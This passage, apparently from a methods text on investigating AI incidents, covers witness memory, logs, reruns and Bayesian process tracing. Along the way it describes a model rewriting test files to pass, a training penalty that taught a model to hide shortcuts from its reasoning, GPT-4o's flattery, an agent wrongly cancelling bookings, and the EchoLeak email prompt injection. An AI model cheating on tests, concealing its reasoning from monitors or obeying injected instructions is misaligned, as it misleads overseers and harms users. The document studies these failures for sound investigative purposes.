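Colleagues can also change what a practitioner remembers. Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan (2003) showed pairs of people a film of a girl entering an empty office. The two people in each pair saw versions shot from different angles, only one of which showed the girl stealing money, but they believed they had seen the same film. Some pairs then discussed the film before everyone gave an account alone.

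Of the people who had discussed the film, 71% reported at least one detail they could have learned only from their partner. Among those whose version had not shown the theft, 60% said the girl was guilty. These details were true, so discussion made the accounts more complete. But a partner's mistake could spread in the same way, and an investigator would no longer know who had seen what.

Post-mortem meetings can distort what participants remember. If one engineer says that the tests looked suspiciously fast, four others may later remember noticing it too. A reader of their accounts might conclude that five people had seen a warning and failed to act on it, when only one had seen it.

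Meetings are still useful because they bring together information that no single person has. In the invented case, a meeting with the infrastructure team might have revealed the update of 7 March. It is probably best for each person to write an account alone before anybody discusses the incident, and for the group to meet afterwards. Separate interviews a month later offer much less protection, since the training team had already discussed the cheating on 20 March.

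### The cognitive interview

Psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher began to develop the cognitive interview in 1984 to help police get more information from witnesses. The interviewer first lets the witness tell the story without interruption, and uses four techniques to help her remember. An interviewer might use them with the engineer like this:

1. Recreate the setting. She pictures her desk on 12 March, the charts on her screen, what else she had to do that day and how she felt about the run.
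2. Report everything. She mentions every detail she can remember, even if it seems irrelevant.
3. Change the order. She starts with the discovery on 20 March and works backwards, or starts from some other point.
4. Change the perspective. She describes what a colleague at the next desk would have seen.

The first technique relies on the finding that people remember more when the conditions of recall resemble the original event's. The others give the witness several routes to the same memory. The second could be especially useful after an AI failure, because a practitioner does not know which details will matter to someone with other information. The engineer might otherwise leave out the faster tests because she had already explained them to herself.

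Köhnken, Milne and colleagues (1999) combined 55 comparisons of cognitive and ordinary interviews. Cognitive interviews produced many more correct details (an increase of 0.87 standard deviations) but also more incorrect ones (0.28). About 85% of the details from cognitive interviews were correct, compared with 82% from ordinary interviews. A review by Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010) also found a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors.

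Suppose an ordinary interview produces 50 details and a cognitive interview produces 70. At those rates, about nine details from the first would be wrong, and about ten or eleven from the second. The cognitive interview would give the investigator roughly 18 more correct details, but each detail would be only slightly more trustworthy.

Most of these studies tested people's memory of a film or a staged event, so researchers could check the accounts. An engineer also has to describe what she thought, and there may be no record of that to check. The change of perspective, which asks a witness to imagine what a colleague saw, may also lead the witness to guess. An interviewer who wants to know about causes might do better to skip that step and ask the colleague.

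### Prompting memory with recordings and logs

An interviewer can also show practitioners a recording of their work. Guan, Lee and colleagues (2006) tested this method by tracking people's eyes while they did tasks on a computer, then asking them to watch a replay and describe what they had been doing. The participants' descriptions agreed well with what they had looked at, and they seldom invented anything. They also explained some of their strategies, which the eye tracker could not record. But they watched the replay soon after the task, whereas an engineer interviewed about an incident may not see her charts again until a month later.

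By the time of the interview, a prompt may create a memory instead of reviving one. If the interviewer shows an engineer a chart on which test times suddenly fall, she may come to believe that she noticed the fall, even if she had only glanced at the page. The wording of a question can have a similar effect. Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" or "hit" each other. A week later, 32% of those who had heard "smashed" falsely remembered broken glass, compared with 14% of those who had heard "hit". An interviewer who asks about "the warning on the 12th" likewise tells the engineer that there was a warning she should have seen.

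Replays can also make an outcome seem inevitable. Roese and Vohs report an experiment in which people learned about a road accident from either a computer animation or text and a diagram. The animation more than doubled hindsight bias. Motavalli and Nestel (2016), in *Complexity in simulation-based education*, therefore question the belief that video helps medical staff to assess simulated emergencies without hindsight. They did not measure the effect of video in such training themselves.

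Whoever chooses the recording can also influence the account. Meguerdichian, Trottier and colleagues (2024), in *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations*, warn that instructors may pick moments from a video that support an opinion they already hold. They base this warning on their experience running such sessions, not on an experiment, but it applies easily to incident reviews. For example, a reviewer who suspects that the hard problems caused the incident will naturally bring a chart of problem difficulty to the interview.

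Motavalli and Nestel suggest pausing a simulation before its outcome to discuss it. An interviewer cannot make the engineer forget that the model cheated, but can stop the replay at 12 March. It would be best to ask what she remembers before showing her anything, and then to show her all the charts as they looked that day, with none enlarged or highlighted. The interviewer should record which details she gave before seeing the charts, because those are better evidence of what she had noticed.

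### Notes made at the time

Someone who writes notes during a training run does not yet know how it will end. The best public example of such notes in AI is the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model that Meta released to researchers in May 2022. For about two months, engineers took turns monitoring the training and recorded crashes, restarts, changes to the settings and their guesses about what was going wrong. Meta published the logbook, which is more than 100 pages long, alongside a paper about the model.

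The paper covers the same difficulties in a few paragraphs. It reports at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures. When the *loss*, a measure of the model's errors, rose out of control, the team found that training could recover if they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model. The paper also briefly lists other changes, including a different method of adjusting the model that the team soon abandoned.

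This summary is fair, but it could easily suggest that the engineers had a standard remedy and applied it. The logbook records the order in which they tried things, what they suspected before each attempt, and the attempts that achieved little. Judging whether a decision was reasonable requires those details, and the engineers would have had trouble recalling them after dozens of similar restarts.

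Notes also have limits. An engineer who explains a crash in a logbook already knows that it happened, so hindsight can affect her explanation even though she does not know how the run will end. Her guess about the cause may also be wrong. People write down only what seems important, and the engineer in the invented case did not think the faster tests were important on 12 March.

Many organisations do not keep such notes. *Learning From Software Failures* (Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten research software engineers at a national space research centre, which the researchers chose because they expected it to have good procedures. All ten said the centre had no formal process for reflecting on failures, and half said nobody documented the lessons. One explained that the team studied a problem to fix it, not "to retrieve some knowledge out of it". Any notes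 the engineers made were scattered across issue trackers, code reviews, meeting minutes and a wiki that few people used.

They relied instead on memory, especially their most experienced colleague's. A project manager once phoned this engineer because a satellite would not start, and the engineer recognised a fault the team had fixed three months earlier. Six of the ten said that knowledge disappeared when people left. A researcher who arrives a year after an incident may therefore find neither a written record nor the person who remembers it.

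The study also includes a small example of why separate interviews help. The most experienced engineer described a questionnaire that staff were supposed to use to learn from failures. When the interviewer pointed out that nobody else had mentioned it, the engineer admitted that people did not use it. In a group interview, junior colleagues might have kept quiet or agreed that the procedure existed.

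These findings are also retrospective accounts, mainly from one department. Two of the ten engineers were coauthors of the study, and the lead author had worked there as an intern. Those ties would normally encourage a flattering picture of the centre, so the criticism of it is fairly credible. Five interviews with engineers in other industries gave similar results. The main obstacle everywhere was lack of time, which suggests that staff will keep up a logbook only if it takes very little effort.

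### Which claims the safeguards protect

The safeguards help most with claims about what happened and what people knew at the time. Prompt written accounts preserve details that witnesses would otherwise forget, and keeping witnesses apart shows who observed what. Notes from before the discovery are the best protection against hindsight, provided someone recorded the relevant detail.

Better interviewing helps much less with claims about cause and prevention. Researchers have mostly tested recall of a film, a news event or people's own earlier estimates, because they can check those answers. Writing down alternative outcomes makes people less certain that the actual one was bound to happen, but none of these experiments tested whether it helps them find the cause of a failure.

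## Whether logs and reruns can settle the cause

AI developers can often come close to repeating an incident with one factor changed, which air accident investigators cannot do with a crash. Developers usually save the checkpoints, training data and *configuration* (the file of settings) they need to restart a training run. Colleagues can use these to test an engineer's claim that hard problems made a model cheat, instead of having to decide how far to trust her.

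### A rerun step by step

In the invented training case, the engineer's colleagues discovered that she was wrong by retraining the model. A careful version of their test would go like this:

1. Turn the explanation into a prediction that could fail. "The hard problems caused the cheating" becomes "With the old mixture, the model will not be rewriting tests by 20 March." The colleagues also decide in advance what counts as cheating, for example editing the test files in more than 1% of attempts.
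2. Choose a checkpoint from before the suspected cause. The team changed the mixture on 9 March, so the copy from 8 March will do. The colleagues also need to restore the *optimiser*, the part of the training program that works out each adjustment to the model, partly from a running record of earlier ones.
3. Repeat the run with nothing changed. This is the comparison run. If the cheating does not come back, they have failed to reproduce the incident, and a clean run with the old mixture would prove nothing.
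4. Change one factor. They go back to the old mixture and leave everything else alone, including the model's access to the test files.
5. Repeat both versions with several random seeds. A *seed* is the number from which a program generates its random choices, such as the order of the problems.
6. Count the runs in each group that ended in cheating.

They then repeat the test with the files locked. Suppose that they use five seeds for each combination and get these results.

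| | Test files editable | Test files locked |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems | 5 of 5 runs cheat | 0 of 5 |
| Old mixture | 5 of 5 runs cheat | 0 of 5 |

Locking the files stops the cheating, and changing the mixture of problems has no effect. All four combinations of mixture and lock are worth testing, because the model might have cheated only when it had both hard problems and editable files. Both would then have contributed, and colleagues who tried only the lock would have missed the role of the hard problems.

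The wording of the prediction matters too. If the model had also cheated with the old mixture, but not until April, the hard problems would have helped make the cheating start earlier.

Repeating the runs with several seeds makes it less likely that chance alone would produce this pattern. If the lock had no effect, and chance decided which five of the ten runs with hard problems ended in cheating, there would be a 1 in 252 chance that all five were runs with editable files. With three editable and three locked runs, the chance would be 1 in 20, and with one of each it would be 1 in 2. Five locked runs without cheating still cannot show that the lock always works. If the lock only reduced the chance of cheating to 45%, about 1 in 20 sets of five locked runs would contain no cheating.

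This kind of luck is common in real training. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) compares two runs of a small language model with the same configuration but different seeds. The loss spiked repeatedly in only one of them. Someone who had also changed a setting between the two runs would probably have attributed the difference to that setting.

### Repairs that look like tests

Developers often go back to a checkpoint, but usually to rescue a run, and a successful rescue can suggest the wrong cause. When Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the loss spiked about 20 times. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that the team returned each time to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. This worked, so blaming the data would have been natural.

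When the PaLM team trained on the same data from a different checkpoint, the loss did not spike. The data could therefore have caused the spikes only in combination with a particular state of the model. The Ling paper *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) similarly attributes spikes to interactions between the data and the state of the optimiser.

In a further test, researchers in the study of quantization skipped every batch on which the loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent average, but this only delayed the spikes. They suspect that skipping data treats a symptom of some deeper instability. Their model was more than 3,000 times smaller than PaLM, so the result may not apply to PaLM. Still, a team that skipped one batch and then saw no spikes for a week could easily have written a post-mortem that confidently blamed the wrong cause.

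Developers sometimes test one claim but leave a related causal claim untested. In *BioMatrix* (2026), a report on a biology model, the developers evaluated checkpoints from before and after each large spike and found no meaningful damage. They also say that unusual batches in a very mixed dataset "most likely" triggered the spikes, but the checkpoint evaluations don't test that explanation.

A log can occasionally settle the cause without a rerun. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose loss dipped 16 times, at regular intervals, in each phase of training. The developers attributed the dips to duplicate samples. They had divided the data for each phase into 16 equal parts, and their sorting method had put the duplicates at about the same place in every part. Removing the duplicates would have been difficult, so they left them in and never saw a run without them. Their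 explanation is still convincing, because it is hard to think of anything else that would produce exactly 16 evenly spaced dips.

### OpenAI's flattering update

Companies' published accounts differ considerably in how much of this testing they are based on. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users excessively, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

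The company's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The software developer Simon Willison found this post thin, but in *2nd May 2025* (Willison, 2025) he welcomed the follow-up post and compared it to a good post-mortem of an outage.

That successor, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave a more complicated cause. The update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

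The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the problem, but it doesn't show which part, because OpenAI removed all the parts at once and reported no rerun that separated them. A full test of three changes would need eight versions of the model, one for every combination of changes, including none. Training each version with five random seeds would take 40 runs.

OpenAI might have been able to look for the cause without training anything new. It had tested the changes separately before combining them, and if it had kept those versions, it could have measured flattery in each. None of its launch tests specifically measured flattery, so a change could have looked beneficial and still have produced most of the flattery by itself.

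OpenAI became more candid when it went from naming one cause to naming several within three days, and its hedges ("may have", "we believe") are accurate. But anyone who cites the May post as proof that thumbs-up ratings made ChatGPT flatter people is claiming more than OpenAI did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* uses the case as an example of a failure whose cause was not obvious even to the developer.

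### Anthropic's three faults

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults in the systems that run the model:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change on 29 August it became more common, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) gives a figure of 16% for the worst hour.
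- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code.
- In the same week, new code exposed a fault in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip. As a result, the model sometimes failed to consider the most likely next word.

Anthropic's evidence is much more direct than OpenAI's, because nobody had to retrain a model to get it. Server logs record where each request went. The stray characters were a distinctive symptom, and engineers could remove the setting and see whether the characters stopped appearing. For the compiler, engineers built a small program that reproduced the fault outside Claude. This took some effort because the fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were switched on. They confirmed that the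 fault had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, where they removed the new code as a precaution.

Anthropic also expanded its explanation publicly over several days. On 9 September it listed two faults, which Willison (2025) copied with their dates in *9th September 2025*. On 12 September it added to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that the second fault had also affected Claude Opus 3. The full post-mortem, published on 17 September, described three faults. Readers can compare these dated entries with the final version, which is rarely possible with a post-mortem.

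Anthropic's broadest claim is the least tested. It wrote that "the problems our users reported were due to infrastructure bugs alone", and that it never reduces a model's quality because of demand or server load. The logs can show that three faults occurred, but to rule out a fourth cause, Anthropic would also have to account for the complaints.

The routing error made this possible. For several weeks it sent some people's requests to the wrong servers while other people's went to the right ones, much as in an experiment. Anthropic could have compared how often the two groups complained about answers given in the same hour. If people whose requests were affected by none of the faults had complained no more than usual, that would have been good evidence for the word "alone".

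This difficulty remains even when a company is willing to explain an incident. After further complaints about its programming tool, Claude Code, Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that its post-mortem had documented the specific technical causes "in full". Only Anthropic is in a position to know whether the explanation is complete, although outsiders can check whether it is detailed.

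### Google's misplaced penalty

The best-tested of the three claims is about the least serious event. Google trains its models with a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as writing special code that passes a test without solving the problem. Dragan and Popa explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that in one training run the penalty mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning too. A model trained this way can avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts, or by taking them without mentioning them in its reasoning.

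Google gives the results in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of words connected with hacking, fell by 61%, while features of the answers that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

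These percentages measure different things, but a rough calculation connects them. Suppose that 26% more of the telltale features means 26% more shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned 89 and left out 11. By the end there would have been 126, of which it mentioned about 80 and left out about 46. The number left out would have roughly quadrupled, while the number mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The 61% fall is in the use of certain words, so the model may also have written less about the shortcuts it did mention.

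An engineer who saw only that drop would have reported that the penalty was working. Google had examined the answers as well as the reasoning, so it could see that the penalty was not working.

Google also had a comparison run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and there the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model write less about shortcuts, but less direct evidence that it caused the rise in unmentioned shortcuts, because the comparison is of how often the model mentioned hacking. Google calls the two runs "comparable", which does not necessarily mean that they differed in only one respect, and a single pair of runs could differ by chance. However, OpenAI researchers had reported the same tendency in 2025, so the result was not a surprise.

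| | What the company measured | What it inferred | What rests on its word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | Good scores in tests before launch, and approval from users who tried the update | Several changes together weakened the main reward signal | What the update contained, what testers said and why managers went ahead |
| Anthropic, Claude | The share of misrouted requests, and a compiler fault that engineers could reproduce | The three faults explain all the complaints | It never lowers quality to cope with demand |
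| Google, small training run | Fewer words about hacking, more signs of shortcuts, more silent shortcuts, and steady mentions of hacking in a comparison run | The penalty taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts | The two runs were otherwise alike, and the penalty was a mistake |

Outsiders cannot repeat these tests on the original models. They can run similar experiments on models they have, but the results may differ. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's coding environments also began to behave badly in unrelated situations. The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this and published its code and some checkpoints. Golechha, Black and Bloom report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that they partly reproduced the effect.

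*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a later attempt with two openly available models, found no such effect. It describes the institute's results as inconsistent, with misalignment scores of roughly 4% to 12% at best and large differences between seeds. The two attempts make it less safe to assume that what Anthropic found also happened in another company's incident. They don't show that Anthropic was wrong about its own models, because the training environments were different and probably less realistic.

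### The records an investigator needs

Investigators can study many incidents involving AI agents without retraining a model, because they need to find out what a finished model did with a particular task. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan set out three groups of records that an investigator should have. The table applies them to the hotel chain's booking agent, which cancelled 400 valid reservations after its supplier updated the model.

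| Records | What they include | What they could show about the hotel's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Every prompt, outside document, piece of written reasoning, response and action, with times, for the model and the software around it | Whether the agent considered asking a person about the group bookings |
| System documentation and access | The exact version, settings and seeds, a log of changes, and access to the same model | Whether Wednesday's update changed how the agent treats doubtful bookings |
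| Tool information | Each tool's version, permissions and errors, and its state before, during and after use | Whether the booking system showed the agent that the rooms belonged to a group |

With all three, the chain could replay Friday night in a copy of the booking system, perhaps 50 times each with the old and new models, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If the old model stopped to ask a person in 46 of its replays and the new model in three, the update contributed to the cancellations. The replays would cost very little and would answer the question that both of the hotel's reviews left open.

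Ezell and colleagues say an incident report should give the exact version of the system, non-sensitive settings and any logs that reveal nothing private. The developer should keep the rest and show it to investigators on request. For a severe incident, investigators might work with the model itself on the developer's premises.

They illustrate the need with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential information, even if the user did nothing. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft repaired it, but the public notices do not explain why the assistant complied. It may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user, or it may have recognized that the text did not come from the user and obeyed it anyway. These two failures probably need different repairs, and an outsider cannot tell which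 one occurred without seeing the assistant's intermediate steps. Even its written reasoning might not be enough, since Anthropic found that models often leave out what influenced their answers.

### When nobody can repeat the incident

Cost is the most obvious obstacle to reruns. Suppose the invented run used 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each. Twelve days of training would cost $576,000, and the 20 runs in the table of mixtures and locks would cost about $11.5 million. With 50,000 chips, those 20 runs would cost $576 million, which no company would spend to find out whether an engineer was right.

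Developers of large models therefore return to an earlier point in training when they have to, then continue with one version. In the main run of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters, 69% of the loss spikes in the first phase and 35% in the second occurred in stretches of training that the developers later discarded. They repeated a lot of training, but they did so to get a finished model.

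The same report shows how this limits what developers can conclude. Spikes persisted throughout the large run but faded in a run with 0.9 billion parameters. The developers think this is probably because the large run kept its learning rate at the maximum for longer. They may well be right, but its model was also far larger, and separating the two explanations would take another large run. Small reruns such as Google's are affordable, but a large model might not behave in the same way.

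Companies also replace and withdraw models. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and the flattering version was available for only a few days. A researcher who wanted to test the May account would have found a different model under the same name. OpenAI could have kept a copy, but someone interviewing its staff a year later would have had nothing to check their answers against. The hotel chain can't do its replay either if its supplier has withdrawn the old model.

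Some logs are deleted or never kept because of privacy rules, often for good reasons. When *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* appeared in 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they kept nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent can spend money or use somebody's accounts. Removing names only partly protects privacy because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, people can sometimes still work out whose data it was.

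During Anthropic's own investigation, the company's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not freely examine the bad answers people were complaining about.

A complete log is also of little use if nobody knows to look for a problem. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that 38.3% of incidents were reported by people rather than monitors. These incidents may often have left traces in Microsoft's logs, but they set off no alarm. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* likewise reports that many users had complained, and that Anthropic admitted the faults in Claude had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

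### What only a witness can supply

Reruns test only the explanations somebody has thought of. The colleagues in the training case could have spent months varying the mixture of problems, the learning rate and the length of the run, and the model would have cheated every time while the test files remained editable. They needed a reason to suspect the files, such as the engineer's remark about the faster tests. Similarly, Palcuie's memory of earlier failures led him to the lost cache that Claude had overlooked.

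Logs also leave out what people did not do. The training log for 12 March would look the same whether or not the engineer had suggested a pause and then given way to a colleague. If that happened, the team would need a rule about who can stop a run. Messages might show what happened if the team discussed it in writing, but otherwise somebody has to ask them.

The most useful part of OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is of this kind. Before the launch, some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. Managers gave more weight to the good results from formal tests and from users who tried the model, and they launched it. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision and promised to let such impressions block future launches.

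Hindsight may have turned a vague unease in April into a warning in May. OpenAI now writes that the testers "were hinting at something important", and notes from the time could show what the testers actually wrote. But repeating the training, even with all 40 runs, could not show how seriously the managers took those comments or whether anybody argued for a delay. Only the people who made the decision can say, and they have the most reason to remember it favourably.

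## How much one account, or many, should change a belief

Most people who read an account of an AI failure can't rerun the training or open the logs, so they have to decide how far to believe the person who gave it. Probability theory offers a method for deciding. Political scientists have adapted it to questions such as why a parliament passed a reform. As with many AI incidents, these questions concern a single event for which the evidence is mainly documents and interviews.

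### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule combines it with what the reader believed beforehand:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a belief of 30% means odds of 30 to 70. A likelihood ratio above 1 should strengthen the belief, one below 1 should weaken it, and one of exactly 1 should leave it unchanged. Evidence can therefore fit a claim perfectly without supporting it, if that evidence would be just as likely if the claim were false. Fairfield and Charman (2022) say in *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference* that they have found many scholars who overstated their evidence because they did not consider this.

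Here is a new example with invented figures. A company plans ten days of evaluation for a customer-service chatbot but stops after four. After the release, the chatbot starts revealing customers' addresses to other customers in long conversations. Two months later, an engineer tells an interviewer that the shortened evaluation let the fault through. This causal claim implies that, with all ten days, the company would have found the fault and held back the release. Before the interview, a reader gives the claim a 30% chance of being true.

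Suppose the claim is true in 30 of 100 incidents like this one, and engineers blame the short evaluation in 24 of those 30, or 80%. The claim is false in the other 70, and engineers blame the evaluation in 14 of those, or 20%. Engineers therefore blame the evaluation in 38 incidents, and the claim is true in 24 of them, so one such account raises the probability that the claim is true from 30% to 63%. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

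The 20% is probably too low. Once everybody knows about the fault, six missing days of tests look like an obvious mistake, and hindsight may lead engineers to blame them half the time even when the claim is false. Engineers would then blame the evaluation in 35 of those 70 incidents instead of 14. The claim would be true in 24 of 59, or 41%, and the ratio would be only 1.6. The engineer is as honest as before, and as likely to blame the evaluation when it was at fault, but her statement is weaker evidence because she might well have made it even if the evaluation was not at fault.

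With the same figures, an engineer who does not blame the evaluation is more informative than one who does. An engineer would not blame it 20% of the time if the claim is true and 50% of the time if it is false, so the reader's belief should fall from 30% to 15%. An interviewer should therefore pay particular attention to a practitioner who rejects the explanation everybody else finds obvious.

### What else might have happened

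A claim can be false in very different ways. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, illustrate this with a murder suspect's glove found at the scene of the crime. The glove is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. They therefore advise researchers to compare a claim with specific alternatives.

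Suppose there are two rival explanations in the chatbot case. The planned tests may never have covered long conversations, so ten days of testing would have been no better than four. Or a tester may have found the fault on the third day and a manager launched anyway. In that case, an engineer who wanted to protect her colleagues might well blame a lack of time, which is less embarrassing than an ignored warning.

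| Explanation | Belief before the interview | Chance that the engineer blames the short evaluation | Belief after she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full evaluation would have stopped the fault | 30% | 80% | 41% |
| The planned tests did not cover long conversations | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A tester found the fault and a manager launched anyway | 30% | 70% | 36% |

Across the two rival explanations, an engineer still has an overall 50% chance of blaming the evaluation when the claim is false, so the claim's probability again rises to 41%. But the probability that somebody ignored a warning also rises, from 30% to 36%, which a reader who considered only the engineer's own explanation would miss.

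Fairfield and Charman also advise researchers to treat the evidence as "this person said X", not as X itself. In one of their examples, a president's adviser says legislators agreed to a pension reform after the president appealed to the public. The rival explanation is that the president's chief of staff bribed the legislators, and an adviser who knew of the bribes might tell the same story. A researcher can't sensibly give the adviser a fixed reliability score, such as 90%, because whether the adviser has a reason to mislead depends on which explanation is true.

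Many accounts also require the reader to judge more than one step, which *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* calls "cascaded" inference. If a witness says the defendant was at the scene of a crime, a court has to decide whether that is true before it can decide what it implies. If the engineer says, "We dropped the long-conversation tests", a reader may be almost certain that she is right and still doubt that those tests would have found the fault.

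### Hoops and smoking guns

Process tracing uses evidence from within a single case, especially about the steps between a suspected cause and the outcome, to judge which explanation is best. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named its four standard tests in 1997. A *hoop test* checks for evidence that a true claim should almost certainly produce, so failing the test counts strongly against the claim. A *smoking gun test* checks for evidence that is unlikely to exist unless the claim is true. A *straw in the wind* test gives only weak evidence for or against a claim, and a *doubly decisive* test can confirm a claim that passes and rule out one that fails.

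Invented figures for the chatbot case show how the tests differ. Each row starts again from a belief of 30%.

| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if the evidence turns up | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: version records show the fault was there before the evaluation | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Smoking gun: a tester warned at the time that four days were too few to find faults in long conversations | 30% | 3% | 81% | 24% |
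| Doubly decisive: the dropped tests find the fault when staff run them now, and the tests from the first four days do not | 95% | 5% | 89% | 2% |

BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, gives timing as an example of a hoop test, because a cause has to come before its effect. An explanation that passes a hoop test remains possible, but passing doesn't show that it is better than the others. The engineer in the earlier training case relied on timing. Her explanation passed because her team's change came shortly before the jump in reward. But the infrastructure team's earlier update, which she had not heard about, also passed.

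Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel drew up ten rules for process tracing that guard against this mistake. The first two are to look widely for alternative explanations and to be equally tough on all of them. In *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, Bennett warns that researchers commonly leave out a plausible explanation, which distorts how they read the evidence for the others. He also says they often examine their preferred explanation in depth and the others only briefly. A company that interviews only the training team about a training failure makes both errors.

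How much missing evidence counts against a claim depends on how likely that evidence would be to turn up if the claim were true. A TASO briefing on process tracing repeats Bennett and Checkel's example of feeling for change in a pocket: if the hand finds nothing, there is almost certainly nothing there. The lack of a written warning from testers at the chatbot company would count heavily against the claim if they put all their concerns in writing, but only a little if they usually raised them over lunch.

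Fairfield and Charman would drop the four names because evidence varies in strength by degrees and Bayes' rule treats all of it in the same way. In one published example they cite, a smoking gun would turn up 20% of the time if the claim were true and 5% if it were false. That ratio of 4 is no better than the engineer's statement before allowing for hindsight. Their mathematical objection is fair, but the names still help an investigator decide what to look for. A hoop test is a quick way to eliminate bad explanations, while a smoking gun may take weeks to find and may not exist.

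### Three engineers and one message

Suppose two more engineers also blame the short evaluation. If a reader treats all three accounts as independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6, or about 4.1, and the belief rises to 64%. Three accounts weakened by hindsight would then seem to be about as strong evidence as one account unaffected by it.

But all three engineers have read the same post-mortem, which attributes the incident to the short evaluation. After hearing the first engineer, a reader should expect the other two to agree with her whether or not she is right. If each would agree 95% of the time when the claim is true and 90% of the time when it is false, their interviews raise the reader's confidence in the claim only from 41% to 43%. If both were certain to repeat the post-mortem, their interviews would not change the reader's confidence at all.

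The general rule is to ask how surprising each new piece of evidence is, given everything already counted. Fairfield and Charman describe an informant who tells a researcher a story in December that a newspaper printed in May. The informant may have got it from the newspaper, so the article adds less than it appears to. They followed this rule in studying why Chile's right-wing opposition accepted a tax increase on the rich in 2005. A finance ministry official and the former president both said that the president had shamed the opposition into it during an election campaign. Since the two had probably discussed the matter often, Fairfield and Charman treated their statements as a single piece of evidence.

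They gave that evidence a ratio of 10 because they trusted the two politicians' knowledge and sincerity. That is generous for politicians' accounts of their own side's success, and a reader who trusted them less could choose a lower figure. They gave a ratio of 1,000 to the finding that the government had considered the same measure several times before and dropped it because the right opposed it. But that ratio applied only against the theory that Chile's stable institutions encourage the parties to cooperate. The same finding had a ratio of only 2 against the theory that the right's wealthy supporters no longer had much to lose from the tax.

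Engineers who have never met or read the same document are better witnesses, but they are still not fully independent. They all know that the chatbot revealed addresses, so if a short evaluation looks like an obvious mistake in hindsight, it will look that way to all of them.

The best solution to this problem is to find something written earlier. Suppose that on the day the company cut the evaluation short, a tester wrote to a colleague that four days were too few to find faults in long conversations. Hindsight can't have influenced that message. If such a message is ten times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the belief rises from 41% to 87%. Without the engineer's statement, the message would have raised it from 30% to 81%, so her interview adds only six points. The interview may still have been essential if nobody would have looked for the message without it.

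The ratio of 10 depends on such messages being rare when a short evaluation is not to blame. If somebody at a company has doubts about most launches, a person who searches thousands of messages after an incident will often find one that looks like a prediction of it. If a similar warning would exist 25% of the time when the claim is false, instead of 3%, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the belief rises only from 41% to 45%. Hindsight affected which message somebody looked for, though not what the tester wrote. An investigator can check for this by searching the messages from a few uneventful launches in the same way.

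### How seriously to take the numbers

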